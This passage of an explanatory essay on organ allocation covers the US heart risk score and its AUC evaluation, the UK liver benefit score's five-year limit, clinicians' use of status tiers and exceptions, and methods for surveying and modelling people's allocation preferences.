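The score is more complicated than a plain weighted sum. In *Exploring a New Framework for US Heart Allocation*, Lyden, White and Parker describe an earlier form of the revision in which the effect of three laboratory values depended on whether the patient had a durable pump implanted in the heart, an interaction like the ones in the interviews. That form of the model estimated the risk for a single week. The six-week risk is found by multiplying the chances of surviving each week and subtracting the result from 1. With a constant weekly risk of 3%,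 the chance of surviving all six weeks is 0.97⁶, or about 0.833, so the six-week risk is about 16.7%.

Transplants make the risk hard to estimate because the sickest patients tend to get hearts first, and nobody can observe how long they would have lived without one. Leaving these patients out would make severe illness look safer than it is. Lyden and colleagues therefore gave more weight to patients who had not received a transplant but resembled those who had. If patients of a certain kind have a 25% chance of going six weeks without a transplant, each one who does so counts as four. The correction works only to the extent that the registry records the factors that led doctors to transplant some patients sooner.

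### AUC and the match-run comparison

The JAMA study used AUC, short for "area under the curve", to compare how well the score and the six statuses separated patients who died within six weeks from those who did not. The AUC is the chance that a ranking places a randomly chosen patient from the first group above a randomly chosen patient from the second, with a tie counting as half. Random ranking would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

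Suppose five patients are waiting and two of them die. The two who died were in statuses 2 and 4, and the survivors were in statuses 2, 4 and 6. Pairing each patient who died with each survivor makes six pairs. The tiers order three pairs correctly, tie on two and get one wrong. Each tie counts as half, so the AUC is (3 + 1) / 6, or 0.67. Suppose a risk score gives the two who died 30% and 12%, and the survivors 15%, 5% and 2%. It orders five of the six pairs correctly, for an AUC of 0.83. Much of the gain in this example comes from breaking ties, which are common in a system with only six levels.

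HealthDay (2026) reports that in a test group of 8,256 patients, kept separate from those used to build the model, the mean AUC was 0.693 for the six statuses and 0.807 for the US-CRS. The researchers compared patients who were waiting on the same date and so competing for the same hearts. The score ranked the patient who would die sooner as more urgent in about 81 of 100 pairs, compared with about 69 for the statuses.

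AUC measures only how well the score ranks patients by risk. If the score doubled every patient's predicted risk, the AUC would stay the same, although every prediction would be wrong. Researchers therefore also check calibration, that is, whether about 10% of the patients given a 10% risk die. A presentation to the OPTN heart committee in August 2025 showed that the score's calibration was off for some groups, particularly patients who held status 2 by exception (OPTN, 2025). The published study found calibration acceptable across the statuses.

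The researchers then used 45,530 donor hearts from 2019 to 2024 to work out who would have been first in line under each policy. Of the patients ranked first under the current system, 11.2% died within six weeks, counting only the time before any transplant, compared with 15.7% of those ranked first under the score. The higher figure is intended, because it means the first offer would more often go to someone who would otherwise die soon. About two-thirds of the patients who actually received hearts would have ranked lower under the score. UA.News notes that the 15.7% applies to a version that keeps the rest of the current allocation structure. A single nationwide ranking by the score would raise it to 23.0%, so the other rules, including those on geography, prevent much of the possible gain in urgency.

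Parker said in a statement that the analysis was "strongly suggestive" that the new policy could save more lives. But the analysis relied on registry data, and nobody has tried the policy. The study did not estimate how many deaths the change would prevent or how long recipients would live after surgery, and sicker patients may live fewer years with a new heart. Hospitals would also respond to a new rule in ways that rerunning old match lists cannot show. The researchers called for full simulations before any adoption, partly to check access for patients with blood group O and those with durable pumps.

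### Adoption in the United States

The OPTN has not adopted the score. It had been planning a points system for hearts, and its *Continuous Distribution of Hearts* describes replacing the current classes with a composite score for each patient. Its board paused that work in July 2025. HRSA's *A Year in Review* explains that the agency had ordered the pause until the OPTN corrected problems with organs allocated out of sequence.

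The risk score could in principle be used without a full points system, to redefine the tiers or judge exceptions. The heart committee discussed such uses in August 2025, but on 16 September it chose two other projects, reforming the exceptions process and improving data on patients with particular heart conditions (OPTN, 2025). The chair expected the pause to last up to about a year. In September 2026, however, a review summarised in *DCD Heart Transplant Outcomes Remain Stable During Rapid U.S. Expansion* (Journal of Cardiac Failure, 2026) still called for the country to replace tiers with continuous scores, and in late October HealthDay still described the six statuses as the current system.

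### The UK liver score and its five-year limit

Since March 2018, the United Kingdom's National Liver Offering Scheme has allocated most livers donated after brain-stem death to named patients across the country, in order of a continuous Transplant Benefit Score. Before then, livers went to transplant centres by geographic zone, and each centre chose among its own patients by estimated need, as Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*.

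NHS Blood and Transplant defines the score as a patient's estimated five-year survival with a transplant from the specific donor, minus their estimated five-year survival on the waiting list. Each estimate comes from its own statistical model. The subtraction combines urgency with benefit, so patients get a low score if they would do well with or without the transplant, or if they would die soon either way.

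The dispute is about the five years. Suppose a younger patient would live 3 years without a transplant and 30 with one, and an older patient would live 1 year without and 12 with. The real models use survival probabilities, but fixed lifespans illustrate the mechanism.

| Years counted | Younger patient's gain | Older patient's gain | Who comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 − 3 = 2 | 5 − 1 = 4 | Older |
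| 10 | 10 − 3 = 7 | 10 − 1 = 9 | Older |
| 15 | 15 − 3 = 12 | 12 − 1 = 11 | Younger |
| No limit | 30 − 3 = 27 | 12 − 1 = 11 | Younger |

With a five-year limit, both patients reach the maximum after transplant, so they differ only in how soon each would die without one. The limit is a cut-off, like P18's rule for dependents. In this example, the younger patient comes first only if the limit exceeds 14 years.

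In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response to the official review of the scheme, seven patient organisations argued that the limit underestimates the benefit for younger people and that more data now exist for counting later years. They also quoted a 2024 modelling study by Attia and colleagues, which found that the algorithm predicts more benefit as patients get older, so some older patients who did not meet the minimum criteria for listing outscored many younger patients with severe disease. This second complaint is about how the models weigh age. If the models overstate the danger that older patients face on the list, a longer time limit alone would not correct that error.

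PSC Support and its co-signatories also called the weights in the score unclear and asked for peer review. They asked for quality of life to count as well. One patient described itching so constant that she could barely sleep or work. Such a patient may suffer badly without being close to death, and a score based only on survival does not account for that suffering.

The official case for the scheme is that it was expected to meet its two aims, increasing the life-years gained from donated livers and reducing deaths on the waiting list (NHS Blood and Transplant, *National Liver Offering Scheme*). After the scheme began, short-term mortality on the list fell and death rates evened out across ages, while more livers went to older patients and fewer to younger ones. The charities accept that fewer people now die waiting, and they attribute the five-year limit to a lack of longer-term data when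 the scheme started. In the example, the older patient has one year to find a liver and the younger has three, so giving the first liver to the older patient might save both. But if the aim is to increase life-years, a five-year limit poorly measures the benefit to anyone likely to live much longer than that.

The British Liver Trust described the review as a choice between keeping the scheme as it was and changing it. The review was complete by December 2025, and Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the implementation. Rowe also co-wrote the 2024 study that criticised the weighting of age. Manas did not say in his message whether the five-year limit would change. NHS Blood and Transplant (2025) said only that its statisticians were helping to evaluate and introduce any required changes so that no patients were disadvantaged.

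### How doctors respond to the tiers

Official rules also affect the facts they rely on. A heart patient's status depends on her treatment, which her own doctors choose. A doctor who believes she is in more danger than her status indicates can move her up by using a device that qualifies her for a higher status. Lyden and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both cite this potential for manipulation as a reason to replace the statuses.

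Hospitals use the statuses differently. Rushakoff, DeVore and colleagues (2026) examined 5,466 transplants at the ten busiest US heart centres. The share of recipients who were in status 1 at the end of their wait ranged from 3.6% to 16.4% across centres, and the share in status 6 from 0.5% to 14.5%. Differences between the centres' patients could account for some of this variation, so the figures do not prove manipulation, but they show that a status reflects the hospital as well as the patient.

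The OPTN has responded by adding conditions. Since 17 September 2025, a patient with a balloon pump or similar temporary device has qualified for status 2 only if drugs that strengthen the heartbeat have already failed to stabilise her. The board approved this change in December 2023. Some patients with temporary devices now do not qualify for status 2 and have no direct route into status 3, so their hospitals have to ask for an exception.

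Exceptions let doctors argue that the rule has left out something important about a patient. This is a sensible correction, but it restores much of the discretion that the tiers had removed. Regional review boards handle between 800 and 3,900 forms a month, most of them about exceptions, and approve a high proportion of the requests. They often decide after the patient has moved to the higher status, so she can receive a heart before the board rejects her request.

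Christopher Almond concluded in Stanford Medicine (2024) that the paediatric heart system "is not actually sequencing patients according to their risk". A follow-up study in March 2026 found that children who moved up by exception were less sick than children who met the standard criteria for the same status. The exceptions made the ranking less accurate by measured risk, though the children's doctors may have seen dangers that the study did not measure.

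### Accepting or declining an organ

Doctors face more pressure when deciding whether to accept an organ than when deciding whether to list a patient. In Ford's *Every Minute Matters*, the cardiologist Michael McCulloch says that doctors have to evaluate over 100 variables to judge whether a donor heart suits a child, and that they typically decide in under 30 minutes. Nobody can weigh 100 variables one by one in that time. Local habits may also partly explain the large differences between US centres in how quickly patients get a kidney.

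Offer records are detailed enough to reveal some of these habits. For example, a doctor might treat donors as old from age 70. Donors aged 69 and 70 differ by about as much as donors aged 68 and 69, so without a cut-off, refusals should rise by a similar small amount at each step. A sudden rise at 70 would suggest that the doctor is using one. The same test works for laboratory values, such as a creatinine (a blood measure of kidney function) of 1.9 against 2.0. Researchers would also have to check that no official rule changes at the same number.

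A quality label, such as a percentile that ranks a kidney against other donated kidneys, can act as a cut-off too. The label sums up facts the surgeon already has, so it should not change the decision much. A researcher could test whether it does by comparing how often surgeons refuse similar kidneys before and after the label came into use, or how often they refuse kidneys rated good under an old label and poor under a new one. Comparing high- and low-rated kidneys would not be enough, since surgeons ought to refuse more of the worse ones.

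Copying other hospitals' refusals is the hardest of these habits to detect. A hospital far down a match run can infer that others have declined the organ, which is evidence against it because they may have noticed a problem. That evidence is weaker if some of those hospitals were also copying. Suppose 80% of kidneys of a certain type are good, and a team that judges for itself refuses 30% of good kidneys and 60% of bad ones. Each independent refusal halves the odds that the kidney is good, so three of them lower the odds from 4:1 to 1:2, or a 33% chance. If the second and third teams only followed the first, their refusals add no evidence, and the chance is still 67%. A fourth team that sees three refusals cannot tell whether they were independent, and may turn down a kidney that is probably good.

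Experience does not remove the moral shortcuts either. For *Israeli Medical Experts' Knowledge, Attitudes, and Preferences in Allocating Donor Organs*, Elalouf (2022) interviewed 25 professionals with at least 15 years' experience and asked them to choose between patients in 11 hypothetical pairs, with the option of "no preference". They put waiting time ahead of the chance of a successful transplant, although they had rated both waiting time and prognosis as highly important. Elalouf also describes a survey by Neuberger and colleagues in which hospital clinicians placed a patient's likely work status among their top criteria, while members of the public named age, outcome and waiting time.

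### What a model would learn from past decisions

McCulloch and the data scientist Michael Porter are building a tool to help doctors judge donor hearts for children, using ten years of US records on more than 20,000 patients. They began by studying which variables doctors use when they accept or decline a heart, and plan to then study which variables predict how patients do. The order is sensible, but a model of acceptance predicts what doctors will do, including what they do by habit, rather than how patients will do.

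If refusals jump at a donor age of 70, a model that fits the records well will reproduce the jump. If hospitals copy one another, the model will treat a string of refusals as strong evidence of a bad organ. It may also reproduce decisions made for reasons that have little to do with the organ. Elalouf mentions nephrologists who felt they had to protect their centre's reputation by selecting "good" patients. A hospital that used the model's predictions to screen offers would add new refusals to the records, and the next version of the model would learn from them.

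A model trained on outcomes avoids some of this, but refused organs have no outcomes. Surgeons offered 100 kidneys from older donors might accept the 40 that look best on inspection, of which 36 work. A model trained only on the transplanted kidneys, with no record of how they looked, will estimate a 90% success rate for this type. If 30 of the 60 refused kidneys would have worked, the true rate is 66%, so the model's estimate is too high. A model trained on acceptance underestimates these kidneys instead, because it counts all 60 refused ones as unsuitable, including the 30 that would have worked.

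The US-CRS is meant to predict deaths and deterioration, not to imitate doctors, but its data still include doctors' past decisions. Of the 1,688 bad outcomes in the training data that Lyden and colleagues describe, 765 were deaths and 923 were removals from the list because the patient's condition had worsened. A removal is a doctor's judgment that a transplant no longer makes sense, and hospitals may differ in how early they make it. The score also counts devices, so a doctor could still raise a patient's priority by choosing one, although the laboratory values would be harder to influence.

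## Collecting judgments that reveal the rule

Researchers who write a survey can choose which patients to compare, whereas hospital records contain only the offers doctors happened to receive. They need to choose carefully because many pairs cannot distinguish one rule from another. Suppose one patient would gain 20 life-years, has 2 dependents and has waited 8 years, while another would gain 10, has 1 and has waited 3. A weighted sum, a feature order, tallying and a cut-off at 10 life-years would all give the first patient the kidney. A respondent who also chooses the first patient shows, at most, that she counts these features in a patient's favour. P4's quick choice in Comparison 2 of the kidney interviews was uninformative for the same reason.

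Easy pairs can take up much of a survey. Freedman and colleagues showed 289 people all 28 possible pairs of eight patients. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major illness. If youth, light drinking and good health all count in a patient's favour, 19 of the pairs are easy and nine involve a trade-off. Easy pairs still help show how often people answer carelessly or disagree about what counts as an advantage. The young, healthy light drinker should win every comparison under any of the rules, and won 94% of them.

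The survey also could not detect cut-offs or differences between patients that respondents ignore, because each feature had only two values. Every patient was either 30 or 70, so someone who treats all patients over 50 alike could give the same answers as someone who counts every year of age.

### Three pairs that separate five rules

To tell rules apart, a researcher works out which patient each rule would choose in each pair and keeps the pairs on which the rules disagree. Three pairs are enough to distinguish five rules, because each rule produces a different pattern of answers. The features below are listed in this order: life-years gained, dependents, years waiting.

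| Pair | One patient | The other patient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (10, 1, 7) | B (20, 0, 2) |
| 2 | C (12, 1, 7) | D (13, 0, 2) |
| 3 | E (5, 1, 7) | F (12, 0, 2) |

With weights of 0.12 per life-year, 0.5 per dependent and 0.1 per year of waiting, the weighted sums are 2.4 for A and 2.6 for B; 2.64 for C and 1.76 for D; and 1.8 for E and 1.64 for F.

| Rule | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
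| Weighted sum with these weights | B | C | E |
| Life-years first, strictly | B | D | F |
| Life-years first, ignoring gaps under 3 | B | C | F |
| Tallying | A | C | E |
| Cut-off at 10 life-years, then counting the rest | A | C | F |

Only the strict feature order gives D the kidney for a single extra life-year. Under the cut-off rule, both patients in each of pairs 1 and 2 reach 10 life-years, so dependents and waiting time are used to choose between them, but E falls short of the cut-off, so F gets the kidney. If reaching the cut-off only earned a point, the choices would be the same as under tallying.

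In every pair, the patient with fewer life-years has one more dependent and has waited five years longer. At the weights above, that advantage is worth 0.5 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.0, or as much as 8.3 life-years (1.0 / 0.12). Someone who thinks it is worth more or fewer life-years will switch from one patient to the other at a different gap in life-years.

| Life-years needed to offset one dependent and five years of waiting | Answers from a weighted sum | Other rule with the same answers |
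|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 | B, D, F | Life-years first, strictly |
| Between 1 and 7 | B, C, F | Life-years first, ignoring gaps under 3 |
| Between 7 and 10 | B, C, E | None of the four |
| More than 10 | A, C, E | Tallying |

No weighted sum gives A, C, F, because choosing A requires a figure above 10 and choosing F requires one below 7. Among these five rules, only a weighted sum gives B, C, E and only a cut-off gives A, C, F, while each of the other three patterns fits two rules.

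A fourth pair can often decide between them. Suppose two people both answer B, C, F, but one puts life-years first and ignores gaps under 3, while the other uses a weighted sum with 0.2 per life-year and the other weights unchanged. If E had three dependents instead of one, the first person would still choose F, who gains 7 more life-years, but the second would switch to E, who scores 3.2 to F's 2.6.

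People also make slips. If someone gives the answer her rule implies 90% of the time, independently for each pair, the chance that all three answers fit her rule is 0.9³, or about 73%. One slip can make her seem to follow a different rule. A person who uses the weighted sum above and slips on pair 1 answers A, C, E, as a tallier would. Asking three versions of each pair and taking the majority answer would raise the chance of getting the right pattern to about 92%, but would require nine questions.

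*Investigating intuitive and deliberate processes statistically* (Glöckner, 2009) describes a method by Bröder and Schiffer that allows for slips. For each rule, the researcher calculates how probable a person's answers would be if that person followed the rule with a constant error rate, then picks the rule that makes the answers most probable. At a 10% error rate, the answers B, C, E have a probability of 0.729 under the weighted sum, nine times their probability of 0.081 under tallying.

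Moshagen and Hilbig (2011), in *Methodological notes on model comparisons and strategy classification*, criticise the assumption that all departures from a rule are random. Suppose a survey has 30 pairs of patients, 3 of which differ by only one or two life-years, and a respondent puts life-years first but ignores gaps that small. If the other features favour the patient with fewer life-years in those 3 pairs, a strict life-years-first rule will match 27 of her 30 answers. This could look like the right rule with a 10% random error rate, but the mismatches all fall on the close pairs, which shows that she is using a different rule.

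Researchers can first test their methods on simulated people. Cousins and colleagues used the kidney interviews to program five simulated decision-makers with different known rules, and *AllotNet*, a project on humanitarian aid, also used a synthetic population. Such a test shows whether a method can recover a rule the researchers thought of, but not what happens when a respondent uses some other rule.

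### Asking people directly

Asking people for their weights would be simpler, but the kidney interviewees could only rank the features. Even an honest ranking is ambiguous, because a feature's importance depends on its range. At the weights above, one dependent counts for more than one life-year (0.5 against 0.12). But if patients gain between 0 and 25 life-years and have between 0 and 3 dependents, life-years can change the score by 3.0 and dependents by only 1.5. Someone with these weights could truthfully rank either feature first.

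A matching question avoids this problem by asking for a trade-off in stated units. For example, how many life-years would B have to gain to have the same claim as A, who gains 10, has one dependent and has waited 7 years? Someone using the weighted sum would answer 18.3. Someone who puts life-years first but ignores gaps under 3 would switch to B at 13, and someone who follows the strict order would switch as soon as B gained more than 10. A tallier could not name a number, because B would still lose by 2 points to 1 even with 50 life-years. The prominence effect may make these answers differ from the same person's choices, so a researcher would want to compare the two.

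Interviews can also reveal rules that nobody thought to test. A survey could have shown that P18 treated one dependent the same as two, but not P18's moral reason for doing so. However, interviews cost more. Keswani and colleagues paid each interviewee at least $20 for a conversation that included three comparisons, while Freedman and colleagues paid each respondent $1 for 28 comparisons.

Explaining a decision can also change it. Four of the 20 interviewees changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant while giving their reasons. This distorts the results for someone who wants to know how people decide when left alone. Keswani and colleagues see such changes more favourably, because discussion may bring people closer to the view they would finally hold, and they suggest adding short interviews to surveys.

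### Tracking what people look up

Process tracing means recording what people do on the way to an answer. A survey might hide each patient's facts behind boxes that respondents click to open. In pair 2, someone who strictly puts life-years first needs to open only two boxes. Someone who ignores gaps under 3 also has to open the boxes for dependents, and someone who uses a weighted sum needs all six. The clicks could therefore distinguish between two people who both answered B, C, F. But opening boxes takes more effort than reading an ordinary page, which may encourage people to skip facts they would otherwise have read.

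Eye-tracking can record which features people look at without requiring them to click. *Lost in the crowd?* reports an experiment in which 32 people chose between conventional and complementary medicine. When the options had three features, 88% to 100% of participants looked at every feature, depending on the question. With eight features, only 50% to 53% did. A single glance at a feature, for either option, counted as looking. These figures are a generous measure of use, since a person can look at a feature and give it no weight.

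Decision time and confidence are easier to record, and *Implementation of the Multiple-Measure Maximum Likelihood strategy classification method in R* (Jekel, Nicklisch and Glöckner, 2010) provides a way to analyse them together with the choices. In the three-pair test, a person who uses the weighted sum should find pair 2 easiest, because C wins by a wide margin. A person who ignores small gaps in life-years should take longest over pair 2, because it is the only pair where she needs a second feature. Times vary for many other reasons, so telling the two strategies apart this way would require many pairs of each type.

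*AllotNet* (2026) describes a questionnaire that collects all three measures across 27 dilemmas about humanitarian aid. Participants see an analysis of their choices only after the last decision, so it should not influence their answers.

### Ignored features in choice experiments

Health economists have for years studied how people ignore features when making choices, which they call "attribute non-attendance". They use discrete choice experiments, in which people choose repeatedly between options that differ on several features. In *How do Design Characteristics Affect Respondent Engagement?*, Jiang, Street and colleagues (2025) analysed the choices of 1,432 Australians, who each compared 21 pairs of health states. Each state specified a level of difficulty, from none to extreme, for mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety.

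The researchers used people's choices to infer which features they had ignored. A person can use or ignore each of the five features, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible groups, from people who use all five to people who use none and choose at random. The researchers estimated the size of each group with a statistical model that gives an ignored feature a weight of zero. They assumed that everyone who uses a feature gives it the same weight.

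When the two states differed on all five features, the model estimated that only 22% to 28% of people used all of them, depending on how the researchers constructed the pairs. When the states matched on two features, the estimate was 28% to 54%. Simpler questions thus seem to have led more people to consider every feature. But for three of the four ways of constructing the pairs, the estimated share who ignored every feature also rose, in one case from 8.5% to 22.9%.

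People's own reports did not match the model's classifications. Of the people classed as ignoring every feature who answered a follow-up question, 56% said they had considered the entire description. They spent a median of 3.2 minutes on the choices, compared with 6.3 minutes for people classed as using every feature, so some of them probably overstated their attention. Others may have cared only a little about some features, which a model that assumes equal weights can classify as ignored.

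*Discrete choice analysis of health worker job preferences in Ethiopia* (Arora, Quaife and colleagues, 2022) shows how large this mistake can be. The researchers asked 404 health workers to choose between jobs that differed on six features, including salary, training and workload. Among the 202 community health workers, a model that gave everyone the same weights estimated that 100% ignored salary and 70% ignored the quality of the facility. When the researchers let the weights differ between people, both estimates fell to 0%. The estimate for workload fell only from 83% to 68%, so differences in weights did not account for all of the apparent neglect.

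In a kidney survey, whether respondents ignore waiting time or give it a low weight affects what a model would do with unusual patients. Someone who gives waiting time a low weight will favour the patient who has waited longer if the gap is wide enough, while someone who ignores it will not be swayed by any gap. Researchers can distinguish the two by including a few pairs of patients with very large gaps, such as 1 year against 15.

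### Letting a program choose the next question

Because a respondent can answer only so many questions, active learning uses a program to choose each question based on the earlier answers. Suppose the program models the respondent's judgments as a weighted sum and must estimate how many life-years offset one dependent and five years of waiting. It starts with a range of 0 to 16, and the respondent's true figure is 8.3.

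1. The program offers a gap of 8 life-years. She favours the patient with the dependent, so the figure is above 8.
2. It offers a gap of 12. She favours the patient with more life-years, so the figure is between 8 and 12.
3. It offers 10, gets the same kind of answer, and narrows the range to between 8 and 10.
4. It offers 9, and the range becomes 8 to 9.

Random questions would often have covered gaps such as 2 or 15, whose answers the program could already predict. But a mistaken answer to the first question would permanently limit this simple program's search to the range from 0 to 8. It would also misclassify a tallier, who favours the patient with the dependent at any gap, as someone whose figure is at least 15.

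Practical methods are less brittle, but they too depend on earlier answers and on an assumed type of rule. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) tested two of them on simulated people. One method fits a model to the answers so far and asks about the pair for which the model's prediction is least certain. The other, a Bayesian method, keeps track of many preferences that could explain the answers and asks the question expected to narrow them down most. Both methods assumed that each person's rule was a weighted sum of patient features. The simulated people judged patients with 3 to 15 features and answered up to 50 questions. The paper compared both methods with random questioning by measuring how well the fitted models predicted each person's choices in 1,000 new pairs.

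Active learning did better than random questions as long as preferences stayed fixed and followed a weighted sum without noise. The researchers then made some of the simulated people simplify partway through, considering only the feature that had mattered most to them. With five features and a change after 10 questions, the Bayesian method overtook random questions within another 10. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, neither method did better than random questions for the rest of the survey, and sometimes they did worse. The same could easily happen with human respondents, who may well start to simplify when they get tired.

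Most of the advantage over random questions also disappeared when judgments followed if-then rules with cut-offs. The Bayesian method was marginally more accurate than random questions after 30 comparisons when there were many features, but with few features both methods were about as accurate as random questions or less accurate. A program that assumes a weighted sum chooses the questions that are most informative about weights, and these may not reveal a cut-off.

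The effect of noise depended on its source. The Bayesian method still did better than asking random questions when people had fixed weights but made errors in close cases. When the weights varied from one question to the next, the two methods did about equally well at almost every level of variation.

Keswani and colleagues suggest discounting early answers if preferences are likely to settle later, or allowing if-then rules as well as weighted sums in the program's models. Discounting early answers would not help with people who simplify because they are tired, since their early answers may be more considered. Allowing if-then rules makes it harder to work out which question to ask next. Researchers have used active learning in surveys of people, including one on allocating healthcare resources, but Keswani and colleagues' simulations did not test whether it beats random questions when people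 judge kidney cases. As a precaution, a survey could mix some random or fixed diagnostic pairs with those the program selects.

### When the questionnaire produces the shortcut

The survey itself causes some shortcuts, which people might not use elsewhere. The eye-tracking results suggest that a long list of features can cause them, since many people began skipping some features. The order of the list may matter too. In the Australian experiment, mobility was listed first and anxiety last. Mobility had more influence in the full sample than among people who used every feature, and anxiety had less. This would be expected if some people read from the top and stopped early, although Jiang and colleagues did not test the effect of order directly.

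The wording of a question can change which features people think of. When Freedman and colleagues asked 100 people what a kidney policy should consider, they gave age as an example, and 80 people named it. They acknowledge that the example probably biased the answers. An open question can also undercount features that do not come to mind. Only 9 people said that a criminal record should count, but the researchers think many more might have said so if asked directly.

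Numbers can also distort people's answers. Some interviewees took their cut-off for waiting time from the dialysis briefing. In Ethiopia, health workers seemed to prefer a salary 20% below average to an average one. Arora and colleagues suspect that the workers read quickly and took "20%" to mean 20% above average. A researcher who trusted the choices would have concluded that these workers did not want more pay.

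Researchers can partly control what people pay attention to. *Would a simple attention-reminder in discrete choice experiments affect heuristics, preferences* describes a survey about livestock markets in which one model estimated that 77% of people considered only the market fee before a reminder, and 49% after it. Practice with the questions may explain part of the fall, but many of those people evidently had no settled policy of ignoring everything else. The way a survey reaches people may also affect their attention. According to *Mode and Frame Matter*, members of an internet panel were more likely to report considering every feature than people who answered by post or in an interview.

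Most of this evidence comes from other topics, so it is uncertain how far it applies to kidney cases. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) also warns that wording and response formats can affect answers about kidney patients, but does not settle how large these effects are. Researchers could measure them by randomly assigning groups to different versions of the same survey. One group might read that patients live 5 to 10 years on dialysis, while another reads a description without numbers. If cut-offs at 5 years appear only in the first group, the numbers in the briefing produced them. The same method could test the effects of the number and order of features, provided all groups also answer some identical pairs.

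## Fitting a model to one person's choices

After a survey, the researcher has a list of pairs of patients and the respondent's choice in each. Fitting a model means finding a formula that reproduces those choices as closely as possible, in the hope that it will also predict her choices between patients she has not seen. Keswani and colleagues argue for a separate model for each person, because their interviewees differed in which features they used and how they used them. The usual formula is a weighted sum with some randomness added. It predicts most answers well but cannot represent several of the rules from the interviews.

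### The logistic model

The standard formula, the logistic model, gives the chance that a person chooses patient A over patient B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · (xA − xB)))

- xA and xB are the two patients' features, listed in the same order.
- w is a list of weights, one for each feature.
- The dot means: multiply each difference between the patients by its weight, then add the results.
- exp(z) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power z.

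In the earlier comparison of four rules, A would gain 10 life-years, has 1 dependent and has waited 7 years, while B would gain 20, has no dependents and has waited 2. With the same weights (0.12, 0.5 and 0.1), A scored 0.2 less than B, so the total in the formula is −0.2 and A has a 45% chance of being chosen. A total of 0 would give 50%, 1 would give 73%, 2 would give 88% and 3 would give 95%, and higher totals would bring the chance closer to 100% without reaching it.

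Multiplying all three weights by 10 would leave the ranking of patients unchanged, but A's chance of being chosen would fall from 45% to 12%. The size of the weights therefore reflects how consistently the person chooses, and their ratios reflect how she trades one feature against another. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar, 2022) represents consistency with a separate number that multiplies the difference in scores. When this number is zero, every choice is a coin flip, and as it grows, the choices approach full predictability.

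A computer finds the weights that make the person's actual answers most probable. Suppose she saw ten pairs of patients in which one had one more dependent and everything else was equal, and she chose that patient seven times. The best weight for a dependent is then ln(7/3), or about 0.85, because it gives a 70% probability of choosing that patient. With several features, the computer adjusts all the weights together.

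The logistic model is a special case of the Bradley-Terry model, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. A Bradley-Terry model gives each option a score, and the chance of choosing one option over another depends on the difference between their scores. The logistic model computes these scores as weighted sums of features, but other Bradley-Terry models can compute them differently, for example with a neural network.

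### Dependents as any or none

Some of the interviewees cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many. Suppose a respondent always chooses a patient with dependents over one without, and flips a coin if both have some. In a survey, she sees every pair of different numbers of dependents from 0 to 4 equally often, with the patients' other features equal. The best-fitting weight is about 0.46 per dependent. The table compares her choices with the model's predictions when this weight is rounded to 0.5.

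| Dependents | Her chance of choosing the patient with more | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 against 0 | 100% | 62% |
| 4 against 0 | 100% | 88% |
| 2 against 1 | 50% | 62% |
| 4 against 1 | 50% | 82% |

In the last row, the difference of 3 dependents gives a total of 1.5, and 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)) is about 0.82, so the model predicts a clear preference although she has none. It also underestimates how firmly she prefers a patient with one dependent to one with none. More answers would not help, because no single weight can make the step from 0 to 1 large and the steps from 1 to 4 zero.

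A researcher who knew about her rule could fix the problem by recording dependents as "yes" or "no". But other people use other cut-offs, such as 5 years of waiting, and some count life-years only for patients without dependents. A general method has to learn such rules from each person's answers.

### Decision trees and neural networks

A decision tree predicts a choice by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "Does patient A have any dependents?" A tree can easily represent cut-offs, and a reader can follow its questions from top to bottom. Comparisons are harder because an ordinary tree asks about one number at a time. To find which patient gains more when each can gain 1, 2 or 3 decades of life, a tree needs seven end points: two if A gains 1 decade, three if A gains 2 and two if A gains 3. Ties need further questions about other features. Each question also divides the data,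 so the questions near the bottom are based on few of the person's answers.

A neural network passes the features through layers of weighted sums, applying a nonlinear function at each layer, and can approximate cut-offs and interactions without anyone specifying them. But its weights do not correspond to steps a person would recognise. The network that Cousins and colleagues used for comparison had two hidden layers of ten units. With five features for each of two patients, it had 231 adjustable numbers, about the same as the number of answers available from the average person to train it.

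Keswani and colleagues see drawbacks in all of these methods. Weighted sums leave out cut-offs and interactions, lists of rules may need to be unmanageably long to cover every case, and neural networks are opaque. Programs can generate explanations for a network's answers afterwards, but the network still processes information differently from a person. They also point out that a model can be easy to read without matching anyone's reasoning. A logistic model fitted to the respondent above is easy to read, but it adds 0.5 for each dependent, which she does not do.

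### Editing each feature, then combining

Cousins and colleagues presented an alternative at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Their model first edits each feature separately, using a function that assigns points to each of the feature's values, and then combines the points across features. The computer learns the points from the person's choices. If the person ignores a feature, all its values get the same points. On a graph of the points, a cut-off appears as a jump, a constant trade-off as a straight line, and diminishing returns as a curve that flattens out.

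For example, suppose the learned functions give 0.12 points per life-year, 1 point for having any dependents, and 0.6 points for having waited at least 5 years. Patient A from the earlier example gets 1.2 + 1 + 0.6 = 2.8 points, and B gets 2.4. The combining stage puts the difference of 0.4 into the logistic formula, which gives A a 60% chance of being chosen. If A had four dependents instead of one, the chance would still be 60%. In the weighted sum, the three extra dependents would raise A's chance from 45% to 79%.

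The model handles interactions through a condition feature, whose value determines which editing functions apply to the other features. If the condition feature is dependents, a patient with no dependents might get 0.3 points for each extra decade of life, and a patient with dependents might get none. The functions depend on each patient's own value, so two patients in the same comparison can get different points for the same number of decades.

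In the experiments, Cousins and colleagues allowed at most one condition feature per person. The program tried each feature and kept the one that best predicted a held-out fifth of the training answers. The researchers also required every editing function either to rise or to fall throughout, and penalised large differences between the functions for different values of the condition feature. These restrictions keep the program from fitting an elaborate curve to a few careless answers, but they also rule out some views a person might hold, such as that a moderate weight is better than both extremes.

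### The axioms behind the two-stage model

Cousins and colleagues also derive the form of their model from axioms, which are general assumptions about how a person's chances of choosing relate to one another. In plain words, these are:

1. **Complementarity.** It does not matter which patient comes first on the page. If A has a 70% chance against B, B has a 30% chance against A.
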